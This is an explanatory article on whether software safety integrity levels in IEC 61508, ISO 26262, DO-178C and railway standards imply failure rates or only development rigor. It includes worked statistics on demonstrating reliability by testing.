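# Do software integrity levels claim a failure probability, or only prescribe development rigor?

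## What an integrity level is, and the two meanings it carries

Suppliers label some programs for industrial machinery, process plants and railway equipment "SIL 3 software". SIL stands for safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems on which people's safety depends. Other industries have their own scales. Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, and civil aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs) from A to E. "Integrity level" is a general term for all of these. On each scale, the more that depends on a piece of equipment, the stricter the level its makers have to meet.

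A buyer can take the label to mean that the software fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours of operation, or that the developers used the methods IEC 61508 lists for SIL 3, with no promise about how often the software will fail. Engineers have disputed for decades which reading is right. Software can meet one reading and not the other. A careful team can follow every listed method and still ship a program with a fatal mistake, and a carelessly written program can run for years without its mistakes causing a dangerous failure.

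*SAFERTOS® Pre-Certified to IEC 61508 SIL3* advertises a small operating system for industrial devices, made by WHIS and certified by the testing body TÜV SÜD to SIL 3, "the highest level possible for a software only component". In support, the company offers a package of planning, design and verification evidence, but it quotes no failure rate. The IEC's own explanation of such labels, which the automation firm Omron reprints in *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, covers both the techniques used and the outcome they are supposed to ensure. It says "SILn software" is short for software developed with suitable techniques "to ensure that" it meets the systematic failure requirements of a particular safety function.

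### Safety functions and the ways they fail

In a chemical plant, a pump might feed a vessel while a control system keeps the pressure steady. A separate protection system monitors a sensor and closes the feed valve if the pressure passes a limit. A *safety function* is an action that a system must perform to keep a hazard under control, which here is closing the valve. A *dangerous failure* leaves the safety function undone or creates a hazard, as when the pressure passes the limit and the valve stays open. If the valve closes when the pressure is normal, the plant loses some production but nobody gets hurt, so that failure is not dangerous. In other systems, a false alarm can be dangerous. Safety consultant Felix Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000) gives the example of a fire system that releases its smothering agent into a room full of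 people when there is no fire.

The valve might stay open because its spring has corroded. That would be a *random hardware failure*, which comes from physical degradation, and engineers can estimate its rate by counting failures across a large population of similar valves. The valve might also stay open because the programmer typed a limit of 80 bar where the specification had 8. That would be a *systematic failure*, which stems from a mistake in specification, design or code and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Every copy of the program contains the wrong limit, so replacing the computer would not correct it. Software does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic.

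Two measures express how often a safety function fails dangerously. The *probability of dangerous failure on demand* (PFD) suits a function that acts only when needed, such as the vessel's trip. According to *Control systems*, by the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, engineers typically assume that a human operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, a PFD of 10⁻¹. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred, but no lower. The *average frequency of dangerous failure per hour* (PFH) suits a function that runs continuously, such as a controller that prevents a turbine from overspeeding. A PFH of 10⁻⁷ means one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running.

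IEC's formal definition of the average PFD fits hardware better than software. It equates the average PFD with mean unavailability, roughly the share of time in which the system is unable to perform its function. In *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, Ladkin shows that a program that restarts cleanly between demands is never unavailable when a demand arrives, so its average PFD is zero even if it responds wrongly to one demand in fifty. A note to the definition lessens this problem by counting failures that the demand itself causes. For software, the useful sense of PFD is the chance that the function fails dangerously when a demand arrives.

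Both measures depend on the inputs and conditions the program meets in use. Their probability distribution is called the *operational profile*. For the vessel, it describes how often the pressure creeps up, how often it spikes, and how often the sensor drops out. Suppose the program mishandles a spike that arrives just after a dropout. That sequence may occur every month at an older plant with loose wiring and never at a plant with new sensors, so the same code can have different failure rates at the two plants. Peter Bishop (2005) makes this dependence explicit in *SILs and Software*, and counts the hardware failures a program has to handle among the conditions it meets.

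### The SIL bands

IEC 61508 has one scale for functions with a low rate of demand, which Redmill gives as no more than one demand a year, and another for functions in high demand or continuous operation. The 2010 edition sets these bands:

| SIL | Low demand: average PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
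| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Each step up the scale cuts the permitted failures by a factor of ten. The columns agree if one rounds a year to 10,000 hours, as Redmill does. A SIL 3 function fails on between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 demands. With one demand a year, that is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. At SIL 4, the same function could fail at most once in 10,000 years.

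Read literally, the lower edges of the bands require a SIL 4 function to fail at least once in every 100,000 demands. Ladkin explains them as limits on what anyone may claim, since IEC does not accept claims better than 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. In a draft of the next edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), IEC justifies the limits as the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and allows that simpler designs might do better.

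### Redmill's bow tie

Redmill draws the derivation and use of an integrity level as a bow tie. On the left, information about hazards, their consequences and their likelihood narrows to a single result, which the analyst turns into a level. On the right, the level widens into the techniques, tests and management procedures that the developers must use.

Some invented figures for the vessel illustrate the two halves. Suppose the control system lets the pressure past the limit once in ten years, and the owner and the regulator will tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which lies in the SIL 3 band. The division is valid only if whatever upsets the control system does not also disable the trip, and Redmill wants a very strong argument for this independence before anyone relies on it.

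Once the project has calculated from frequencies that it needs SIL 3, the programmers look up that level in another set of tables, where IEC marks techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended". Bishop's examples are module testing, programming standards, static analysis (checking code without running it) and formal proof. According to Redmill, even SIL 1 requires a standard quality system, repeatable and documented procedures, thorough verification and independent assessment. Higher levels keep these requirements and add further rigor.

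The figure of one in 2,000 is used to set the integrity level, the knot of the bow tie, but the level then prescribes only a list of methods. Redmill describes the choice of methods for each level as the product of value judgments about what would support a reasonable claim to have met it, and points out that the level is dispensable because a standard could map the risk figure directly to the methods. A supplier who now claims to have applied the processes for SIL 2 could instead claim to have applied those "appropriate to a reliability of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour", which would make the gap between applying the processes and achieving the rate much easier to see. The rate and the methods share a name because a committee placed them in the same row, which is not evidence that the methods achieve the rate.

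### How the levels acquired numbers

The history partly explains the double meaning. HSE saw a need for guidance on computers in safety roles as early as 1981, when it issued the booklet "Microprocessors in Industry". In 1987 it issued guidelines on programmable electronic systems. According to Brazendale (1995), feedback on the guidelines showed demand for a generic standard, and work began on a draft that IEC then numbered 1508. The finished standard is IEC 61508.

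HSE introduced a "level of safety integrity" in those guidelines because programmable systems were likely to contain design faults, chiefly in software, and people at the time thought such faults could not be treated probabilistically. According to Bishop, the level was an alternative to a probability. Before any rates were attached to it, it already denoted both how well the overall safety function had to avoid systematic failures and a suitable set of software development methods.

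IEC 61508 then attached bands of dangerous failure rates to the levels, which HSE had devised for want of a usable number. Redmill reports that the standard's drafters did this for two reasons. They expected numerical values to become useful for systematic failures if testing and measurement improved, and the values gave different industries a common reference point. The British motor industry's 1994 guidelines, which Redmill also describes, used terms ranging from "reasonably possible" to "extremely improbable" without figures, because their drafters did not think anyone could measure low software failure rates with confidence.

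Bishop takes the bands to imply that the software inside a safety function should not fail more often than the band for the whole function allows, and that the techniques listed for a level should be able to produce software that good. Neither implication follows logically from the tables, and he disputes that the second has any technical basis.

### Required, achieved and evidenced rates

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what failure rate the situation requires, what rate the finished system achieves, and what evidence there is that it achieves that rate.

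The vessel's required rate is one failure in 2,000 demands. It comes from the risk analysis and doesn't depend on the software. The achieved rate is how often the finished system actually fails on demand at its own plant, under its own operational profile. It might be zero, if the program has no dangerous fault and the hardware doesn't fail, or it might be one in ten, whether or not anyone knows it. The evidence consists of review records, test results, proofs and operating history. There can be very little of it for an excellent program and a great deal for a bad one.

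Redmill writes that a SIL is first a target, so it answers the question about requirements. Problems arise when people use it to answer the other two. He cites a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, about a faulty argument that practitioners make: the customer required a SIL 3 system, I followed the standard's process for SIL 3, therefore I have built a SIL 3 system. The argument draws a conclusion about what was achieved from premises about what was required and what work was done. Hamilton and Rees offer a sound version with a more modest conclusion, that the developer followed the process and generated the evidence appropriate to SIL 3, and that an assessor confirmed the process was followed. Redmill adds that in practice this evidence is usually too weak to show that the system meets its SIL, though it does increase confidence in the software.

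Certifiers separate the questions more carefully than the shorthand suggests. The certification firm exida (2021) renewed a certificate that grades the DeltaV SIS logic solver, an industrial computer that executes a plant's safety logic, as "SC 3 (SIL 3 Capable)". SC stands for systematic capability, IEC 61508's non-numerical grade, from SC 1 to SC 4, for how well an element's makers protected it against systematic faults. exida explains that SC 3 means the manufacturer met the design process requirements of SIL 3. A separate table lists failure rates for each part. The unit's common section, for instance, has 3 or 4 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, depending on the configuration. The certificate gives no corresponding figure for design mistakes. exida also requires whoever builds the complete safety function to verify its PFD or PFH for each application.

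A manufacturer can also earn such a grade by a route other than process. Under IEC's rules, which Omron reprints in *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, it can establish a subsystem's capability by meeting either the design requirements for the level or separate requirements for equipment "proven in use". Two products with the same grade may therefore have quite different kinds of evidence behind them, so a buyer has reason to ask which kind supports a product's grade.

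The third edition of the IEC standard addresses part of the problem. Voting on it closed on November 13, 2026, but it has not yet been published. IEC (2026) lists among the edition's main changes a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element achieves, which should make the shorthand harder to misuse. But achieved systematic capability is still a grade of protection against faults, so a reader who wants the software's achieved failure rate has to find it elsewhere.

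A trained component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from weights that a training procedure has fitted to data, such as a neural network that detects people in front of a machine. Here, the weights are frozen during use. Trained components sharpen the dispute because nobody specified, wrote or reviewed their weights line by line. The methods listed for SIL 3 therefore apply to much less of the component, but it is just as important to know how often it will fail.

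## What the standards say about software and numbers

IEC 61508 supports both readings of an integrity level. It defines integrity as a probability, but its software requirements consist almost entirely of development techniques. Committees in other industries faced the same difficulty and mostly avoided assigning failure probabilities to software, though some were much more open about this than others.

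### How IEC 61508 defines integrity

Part 4 of the 2010 edition defines safety integrity as the probability of a safety-related system "satisfactorily performing the specified safety functions" under all the stated conditions and within a stated period. It defines software safety integrity as the part of safety integrity that relates to dangerous systematic failures attributable to software. Software integrity is therefore part of a probability, which, taken alone, would suggest that the standard requires a failure rate for code.

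In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) see some confusion in this notion of software integrity. They imagine a reactor vessel whose temperature sensor briefly reports a false spike. The software should open a relief valve and start emergency cooling, but it doesn't. Nothing dangerous follows, because the vessel was never hot. The failure counts against the system's safety integrity, since the function did not perform, but not against software safety integrity, which covers only dangerous modes of failure. Anyone measuring software integrity from operating records would first have to decide whether to include such cases.

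The analyst assigns a SIL to the whole safety function, and the software that helps to carry out the function inherits that SIL, rather than getting one from an estimate of how often the software fails. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that any code the developers cannot separate from this software inherits the SIL too. If the trip logic for the pressure vessel shares memory with a data logger, and nobody can show that the logger does not interfere with it, the logger also becomes SIL 3 software. Ladkin and Littlewood call it an apparent oddity that the SIL sets a reliability requirement for the function, but nobody has to demonstrate the reliability that this implies for the software.

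### From meeting the requirements to claiming the rate

IEC connects the two readings in one sentence of the standard's introduction. It says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but allows a project that has met all the standard's requirements to claim that the target PFD or PFH for a specified safety function "can be considered to be achieved".

IEC permits this claim but offers no measurement to support it. According to IEC, the requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults rest on industry experience and judgment. The permission applies to a whole safety function, not to a piece of software, and depends on meeting every requirement, including the hardware calculations and the final validation. Even so, it comes close to the argument from process to achievement that Hamilton and Rees rejected. The vessel's owner may enter one failure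 in 2,000 demands in the plant's risk analysis, although nobody can generally say how much of that allowance the software uses.

The sentence about what a designer may claim was probably added in 2010, because in IEC's marked-up comparison of the 1998 and 2010 editions it carries one of the numbered comments that accompany changes. The comparison also shows that IEC removed wording from the introduction. The 1998 introduction described the target failure measures as "numerical" and presented 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as limits on what anyone could claim. The 2010 introduction omits "numerical" and the mention of claims, and the same figures now limit the targets themselves.

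Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* gives IEC's explanation that engineers do not widely accept conventional reliability analysis for systematic behavior, so a project can generally demonstrate its numerical targets only for random hardware failures. Assessors have to judge the measures taken against software faults qualitatively. IEC still regards the SIL bands as a valuable framework for comparing levels of achievement. On that account, SIL 3 software should have better protection against faults than SIL 2 software, but the factor of ten between the bands doesn't measure how much better.

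### What Part 3 asks of software

Part 3 covers software from its specification through architecture, choice of programming language, detailed design, testing, validation and later modification. Most of these stages have a table of techniques. "HR" marks a technique as highly recommended, and a team that leaves it out must justify the omission and agree it with the assessor. "R" means recommended, and a dash means that IEC makes no recommendation for or against. These rows come from the 2010 tables on module testing, dynamic testing and validation:

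| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | R | R | R | HR |
| Formal verification of modules | – | – | R | R |
| Probabilistic testing at validation | – | R | R | HR |

The coverage rows measure how much of a program the tests exercise. Suppose the vessel's program closes the valve if the pressure is over the limit and the sensor is healthy, or if an operator presses a stop button. One test that closes the valve executes every statement, and a second that leaves it open covers the remaining branch. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four of the eight possible combinations.

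All four tests can pass on a program that has a limit of 80 bar where the specification has 8, if the testers use 5 bar for normal pressure and 90 bar for high pressure. A test at 9 bar would expose the mistake. MC/DC makes it more likely that testing will find certain faults, so it is reasonable to ask for it at SIL 4, but 100% coverage can't be converted into a PFD.

Probabilistic testing is the only technique in these rows that yields a failure rate. Testers run the program on inputs that represent its expected use and count the failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) notes that IEC highly recommends the technique for validation at SIL 4 and puts the supporting statistics in an annex that is only informative. A SIL 4 team can omit probabilistic testing if it has a good enough justification, and a SIL 1 team need not consider it.

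IEC also offers a way to choose techniques by what they achieve, which is a better reason than their place in a table. Another informative annex lists properties that each stage should have, such as a complete specification or a design free of internal faults, and grades how rigorously a technique establishes them. The lowest grade covers tests that rely on a tester's judgment, the middle grade covers tests with an objective criterion such as a coverage target, and the highest covers systematic reasoning such as a formal proof. SIL 1 and 2 need only the lowest grade, SIL 3 calls for objective criteria where they are available, and SIL 4 calls for the most rigorous technique available. The properties still describe the documents and code, and an assessor can confirm all of them without learning a failure rate.

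### Systematic capability is a grade of confidence

The manufacturer of a software element summarizes this work as a systematic capability (SC) grade. In the 2010 edition, the grade measures confidence that the element's systematic safety integrity meets the requirements of a given SIL, provided that the user follows the element's safety manual. Part 4 defines safety integrity as a probability, so SC 3, read strictly, expresses confidence that the probability of failure is low enough for SIL 3. The standard grades this confidence from 1 to 4 but doesn't quantify it, so an engineer cannot convert SC 3 into, say, 95% confidence in a PFD below 10⁻³.

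The rule for combining elements also shows that the grades aren't probabilities. Under Part 2 of the 2010 edition, a designer can use two sufficiently independent SC 2 elements in such a way that only faults in both would defeat the function. The designer may treat the pair as SC 3, but may not repeat the step to reach SC 4. If SC 2 stood for a PFD just under 10⁻², and the two elements failed independently, the pair would have a PFD just under 10⁻⁴:

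10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴

That lies in the SIL 4 band, so multiplication would raise the pair by two levels where the rule allows one.

IEC has good reason to be cautious about combining elements. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers work separately from the same requirements. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed together on many more tests than expected. If IEC treated systematic capability as a failure rate, it would need to estimate this dependence between failures before it could combine two elements. Because IEC treats it as a grade, it can allow one step of credit as a matter of judgment.

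### The third edition

The final vote on the third edition closed in November, and the edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 in June 2026. The drafts IEC circulated in February 2025 show how the committee was separating the required SIL from the achieved systematic capability, though the published wording may differ.

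In the introduction to the draft of Part 3, IEC describes systematic capability as "a measure of confidence" that a system meets the safety requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. The corresponding 2010 sentence referred to the requirements of a specified SIL, so the new description also drops the indirect reference to a probability. IEC grades the software techniques against the required systematic capability, whereas IEC (2025), in the draft of Part 2 on hardware and systems, grades its techniques against the SIL.

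In a note in the draft of Part 1, IEC writes that the standard can apply to parts of a safety function but does not provide "a final SIL statement" for a part. An operating system is such a part, so a certificate that calls one "SIL 3" would go beyond what the note allows. exida's label, "SC 3 (SIL 3 Capable)", fits the note better. If the note stays in the final version, buyers can cite it when asking suppliers what a SIL label on a component means.

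IEC nevertheless kept the sentence linking compliance to a number in the drafts of Parts 1, 2 and 3, and in Part 2 it even replaced "target failure measure" with "target failure rate". It also kept the accompanying concession that systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The new edition should therefore make it harder to read SC 3 as a failure rate for software, but it will not stop a project from claiming a failure rate for the function on the basis that it met the requirements.

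The edition also expands the ways to achieve the grade. The draft of Part 3 incorporates IEC's separately published rules for reusing existing software and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4. IEC has also revised the statistical annex on equipment "proven in use". The software part contains little on artificial intelligence beyond references to other guidance.

A companion specification on mathematical and logical techniques again ties the grade to the SIL. According to a summary by DIN (2026), the German standards institute, successful use of the techniques raises confidence that software meets the requirements of its function's SIL, which increases the software's systematic capability. The confidence described in the specification therefore concerns the function's SIL, which has a failure rate attached, while the confidence described in the new Part 3 concerns protection against faults.

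### ISO 26262: numbers for hardware only

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, but analysts using it choose a level without calculating a tolerable failure rate. They grade how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver or others could keep control. The worst grade on all three scales gives ASIL D, and lowering any one grade by one step gives ASIL C.

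Part 5 sets numerical targets for hardware. The analyst estimates how often random hardware failures would violate a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement such as "the car must not brake without a command". The target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C, with no target for ASIL A. A company may instead derive a target from field data on similar designs that it trusts. ISO adds in a note that the figures have no absolute significance and serve to compare a new design with existing ones. So even for hardware, where failure rates can be estimated from populations of parts, the targets are not meant as forecasts.

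Part 6, on software, has no such targets, so a team with ASIL D software can comply fully without estimating how often the software fails. It has method tables much like IEC's, with "++" for highly recommended and "+" for recommended. MC/DC has "+" for ASIL A to C and "++" for ASIL D, while branch coverage has "++" from ASIL B upward.

ISO's rule for splitting a requirement keeps development methods separate from numerical targets. Engineers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop each one with the methods for ASIL B, but the hardware target for the safety goal as a whole remains below 10⁻⁸ per hour. An ASIL is therefore not simply another name for a failure rate, because the methods can change while the target stays the same.

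The numerical targets also don't match from one scale to another. Engineers who compare the scales by the rigor of their methods usually put ASIL D near SIL 3, but the hardware target for ASIL D would fall in the SIL 4 band.

### Civil aviation: a number for the aircraft and none for its software

In guidance for large airplanes, American and European regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition, normally one that would cause the loss of the aircraft, to have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They derived this figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, so the regulators allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, which gives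 each one 10⁻⁹.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, comes from RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards. Its software levels follow from the worst failure condition that the software could cause or contribute to. Each level then brings a number of objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements, and the developers have to satisfy them with evidence:

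| Software level | Worst failure condition | Target for the condition, per flight hour | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Decisions |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | None |

The table combines targets from the regulators' guidance with objectives from RTCA, so a reader may connect two things that the authorities kept separate. From level B to level A, the target falls by a factor of 100, while developers must meet two more objectives. The number of objectives that require independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work, rises from 18 to 30. These changes may well remove faults, but nobody derived them from the factor of 100.

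RTCA explicitly rejects treating software levels as failure rates. In the passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, it warns that meeting a level's requirements does not give a program a failure rate. It adds that safety analysts cannot use rates based on software levels as they use hardware failure rates. RTCA also declines to give guidance on models that predict reliability from measures of development, such as the rate at which a team finds defects, because the models available at the time did not justify confidence. IEC is less direct about SILs: it acknowledges the same difficulty but still allows a numerical claim.

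Suppose a flight-control system has two independent channels, and each loses its output through a hardware fault once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the target. But both channels run the same program, so one mistake in it could disable both. If that happened once in 100 million hours, the total would be about 10⁻⁸, ten times the target, and nearly all of it would come from software. The program's level doesn't give the analyst a failure rate to include, so the safety analysis calculates a probability only for the hardware and relies on level A development for the software.

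The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not always accept that substitution. Daniels and Tudor report EASA's position that development assurance cannot be the only protection against a common error that leads to a total loss of flight controls. EASA promotes dissimilar software as a further defense, although it says it requires independence rather than dissimilar software as such. The American regulator took a different view, and in 2022 the two were trying to agree on a position. EASA's request for a further defense implies that it does not believe level A guarantees 10⁻⁹.

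### Railways: the same measures for two levels

CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, wrote a family of railway standards that includes EN 50126, on the safety of the whole system, and EN 50129, on electronic signalling. The analyst works out a tolerable rate of dangerous failure for each safety function and reads the SIL from a table with the same bands as IEC's PFH scale. A function with a tolerable rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour gets SIL 4.

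The calculation that follows leaves out systematic failures. CENELEC reasons in EN 50129 that quantitative methods cannot assess integrity against such failures, so the SIL groups methods and tools that should give appropriate confidence. An assessor who finds a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour in a signalling system's safety case therefore learns something about the hardware, but learns only that the software's developers were supposed to use the SIL 4 measures.

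EN 50128, the software standard of 2011, makes it even harder to read a software integrity level as a failure probability. It prescribes the same software measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, and likewise for SIL 1 and SIL 2. For example, it recommends branch coverage at the lower two levels and highly recommends it at the upper two. Yet the tolerable rate for a SIL 4 function is a tenth of that for a SIL 3 function. The complete functions might still differ by that much, because the SIL 4 function has a stricter hardware target, but the software measures cannot account for the difference.

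In 2023 CENELEC replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716, which also covers software on board trains. The new standard uses the term "basic integrity" for software below SIL 1. It still grades techniques by level and gives software no failure rate of its own.

### Two older designs

The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) issued guidelines for the British motor industry in 1994. They had engineers grade a malfunction by how much control the driver would keep, from level 0 for a nuisance to level 4 for a malfunction that left nobody in control. Each level had a failure rate expressed in words and also set the development work. Level 1 required a structured method of specification and design, and level 4 required a formal specification of the complete system.

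MISRA states the rates in words and gives no rule for converting them to numbers. An engineer can compare "remote" with "very remote", but cannot add either to a hardware failure rate or check it against a regulator's limit without first choosing a number for it.

The UK Ministry of Defence kept the numbers in the 1996 issue of Defence Standard 00-56, but used them as claim limits. The claim limit for an integrity level was the lowest failure rate that a contractor could claim for a function at that level. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysis of a weapon's safety interlock predicts one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and the claim limit for its level is one in a million hours. The contractor may use only one in a million in the safety argument. Better hardware won't improve that figure, because the limit allows for design mistakes that the hardware analysis leaves out.

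A claim limit relies less on the development process than IEC's introduction does. IEC lets a compliant project claim that the function has reached its target. The ministry's limit stopped a contractor from claiming anything better than a set rate, and the contractor still needed evidence for that rate. Both committees had to choose their figures by judgment. A limit set too generously could still allow an overstated claim, but a contractor could never claim a figure merely for having followed the process. The ministry dropped prescribed integrity levels in the next issue of its standard, in 2004, and asked contractors for a reasoned safety case instead.

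### The standards side by side

In the table below, "function" includes the aviation regulators' failure conditions, and the hardware figures concern random failures only.

| Standard | Number for the function? | Number for hardware? | Number for software? | What the level requires of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes, a PFD or PFH band for each SIL | Yes, calculated and compared with the function's target | None to demonstrate, although the definitions make software integrity part of a probability | Techniques graded by level, leading to a systematic capability |
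| ISO 26262 | No, the ASIL comes from severity, exposure and controllability | Yes, below 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C and 10⁻⁸ for D | No | Methods graded by ASIL |
| DO-178C, with the regulators' guidance | Yes, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic condition | Yes, as part of the calculation for the condition | No, and RTCA rules out inferring one from the level | Up to 71 objectives, some with independence |
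| EN 50126, 50128 and 50129 | Yes, a tolerable rate for each SIL | Yes, calculated and compared with the function's target | No, the calculation leaves out systematic failures | Techniques graded by SIL, the same for 1 and 2 and for 3 and 4 |
| MISRA (1994) | In words only | No | No | Development measures graded by level |
| Defence Standard 00-56 (1996) | Yes, with a limit on the rate a contractor could claim | Yes, subject to the same limit | Only indirectly, through the claim limit | Development rigor graded by level |

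## Whether software can have a failure probability at all

The vessel's program will do the same thing whenever exactly the same conditions recur, whether that means closing the valve correctly or leaving it open. Some engineers infer that a failure probability for software makes no sense. Daniels and Tudor write that when a reliability engineer asks for the software's figure, the answer is 1 or 0, because the program is either right or wrong. On this view, SIL 3 could not be a failure rate for code and could only describe how carefully the developers worked.

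### Where chance enters

The word "systematic" causes some of the confusion over whether software can have a failure probability. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that the word describes how a fault produces a failure, not the sequence of failures an operator sees over the years. That sequence is uncertain even though the program is fixed, because nobody can predict when a triggering input will next arrive. Littlewood first wrote down this argument in the 1980s and repeated it to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015).

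In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli accept that software is either correct or incorrect against its specification, and that software reliability is meaningless in that sense. But they also accept that the surrounding system feeds the program a random sequence of inputs, so its errors occur at random too.

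The vessel's program mishandles a pressure spike just after a sensor dropout. If one demand in 2,000 at the older plant follows that pattern, the program's PFD there is 5 × 10⁻⁴, because it fails on all of those demands and no others. At the plant with new sensors, its PFD is zero.

Ladkin and Littlewood put this in general terms. Let D(d) be the proportion of demands that present the input d, and let F(d) be 1 if the program handles d wrongly and 0 if it handles d correctly. Then

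PFD = the sum of D(d) × F(d) over all possible inputs d.

F is fixed because software fails systematically. The only randomness is in D, the operational profile. Ladkin (2017), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, illustrates this with an urn in which each ball stands for one run of the program. Each ball is numbered for its input and is white if the program handled that input correctly and black if it didn't. The balls never change color, but a ball drawn at random has a definite probability of being black.

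A program can therefore contain a fault for its whole life and almost never fail. Littlewood cites data Adams published in 1984 on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Every copy had those faults from the day it was installed. Such a program is "wrong", but knowing that doesn't help a plant owner decide whether to rely on it for the next twenty years.

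### The Bernoulli model

To estimate a PFD from tests, an engineer needs a model of how failures occur. The simplest is a *Bernoulli process*, a series of trials that each end in success or failure. It assumes *independence*, meaning that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the outcome of another, and *constancy*, meaning that the probability of failure is the same in every trial. Tosses of one coin satisfy both assumptions, even if the coin is biased.

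For the vessel, a trial would be one demand, in which the program starts from a known state, the pressure passes the limit, and the valve either closes or stays open. For a program that controls something continuously, the equivalent is a *Poisson process*, in which failures occur at a constant average rate and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next.

Suppose the true PFD is p. The program then survives one demand with probability 1 − p. Because the demands are independent and p is constant, it survives n demands in a row with probability

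(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a program's PFD is 10⁻², its chance of passing 300 realistic tests without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So a program that passes all 300 either has a lower PFD or has produced a result that would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians express this as 95% confidence that the PFD is below 10⁻².

For a general confidence C, the testers need enough failure-free demands to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

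n = −ln(1 − C) / p.

Showing that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below p takes about 3/p failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive the same relation as an upper bound on the PFD after a given number of failure-free tests, and note that the approximation is conservative. For continuous operation, hours replace demands.

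If the vessel's trip needed only SIL 2, its PFD would have to be below 10⁻². Demonstrating that takes 300 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 460 for 99%. At one real demand a year, this would take centuries, but a test rig that simulates one demand a minute could run 460 in under eight hours.

A SIL 4 controller that runs continuously must average less than one failure per 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million failure-free hours, which is about 34,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

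Confidence in this sense means that a program worse than the bound would probably have failed the test. Many people would prefer a direct probability that the program will keep working, but to calculate one they have to state what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate it for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, that observer should give even odds that the program will run for another t hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give very little reason to expect a million.

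### Why the IEC table has figures ten times higher

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the informative annex on statistics, has a table of the failure-free history that previously developed software needs at each SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper to replace the annex with something more helpful, and their figures are a tenth of IEC's. These are the numbers of clean demands at 99% confidence:

| SIL | PFD band | Annex D | Ladkin and Littlewood |
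|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 460,000 | 46,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 46,000 | 4,600 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 4,600 | 460 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 460 | 46 |

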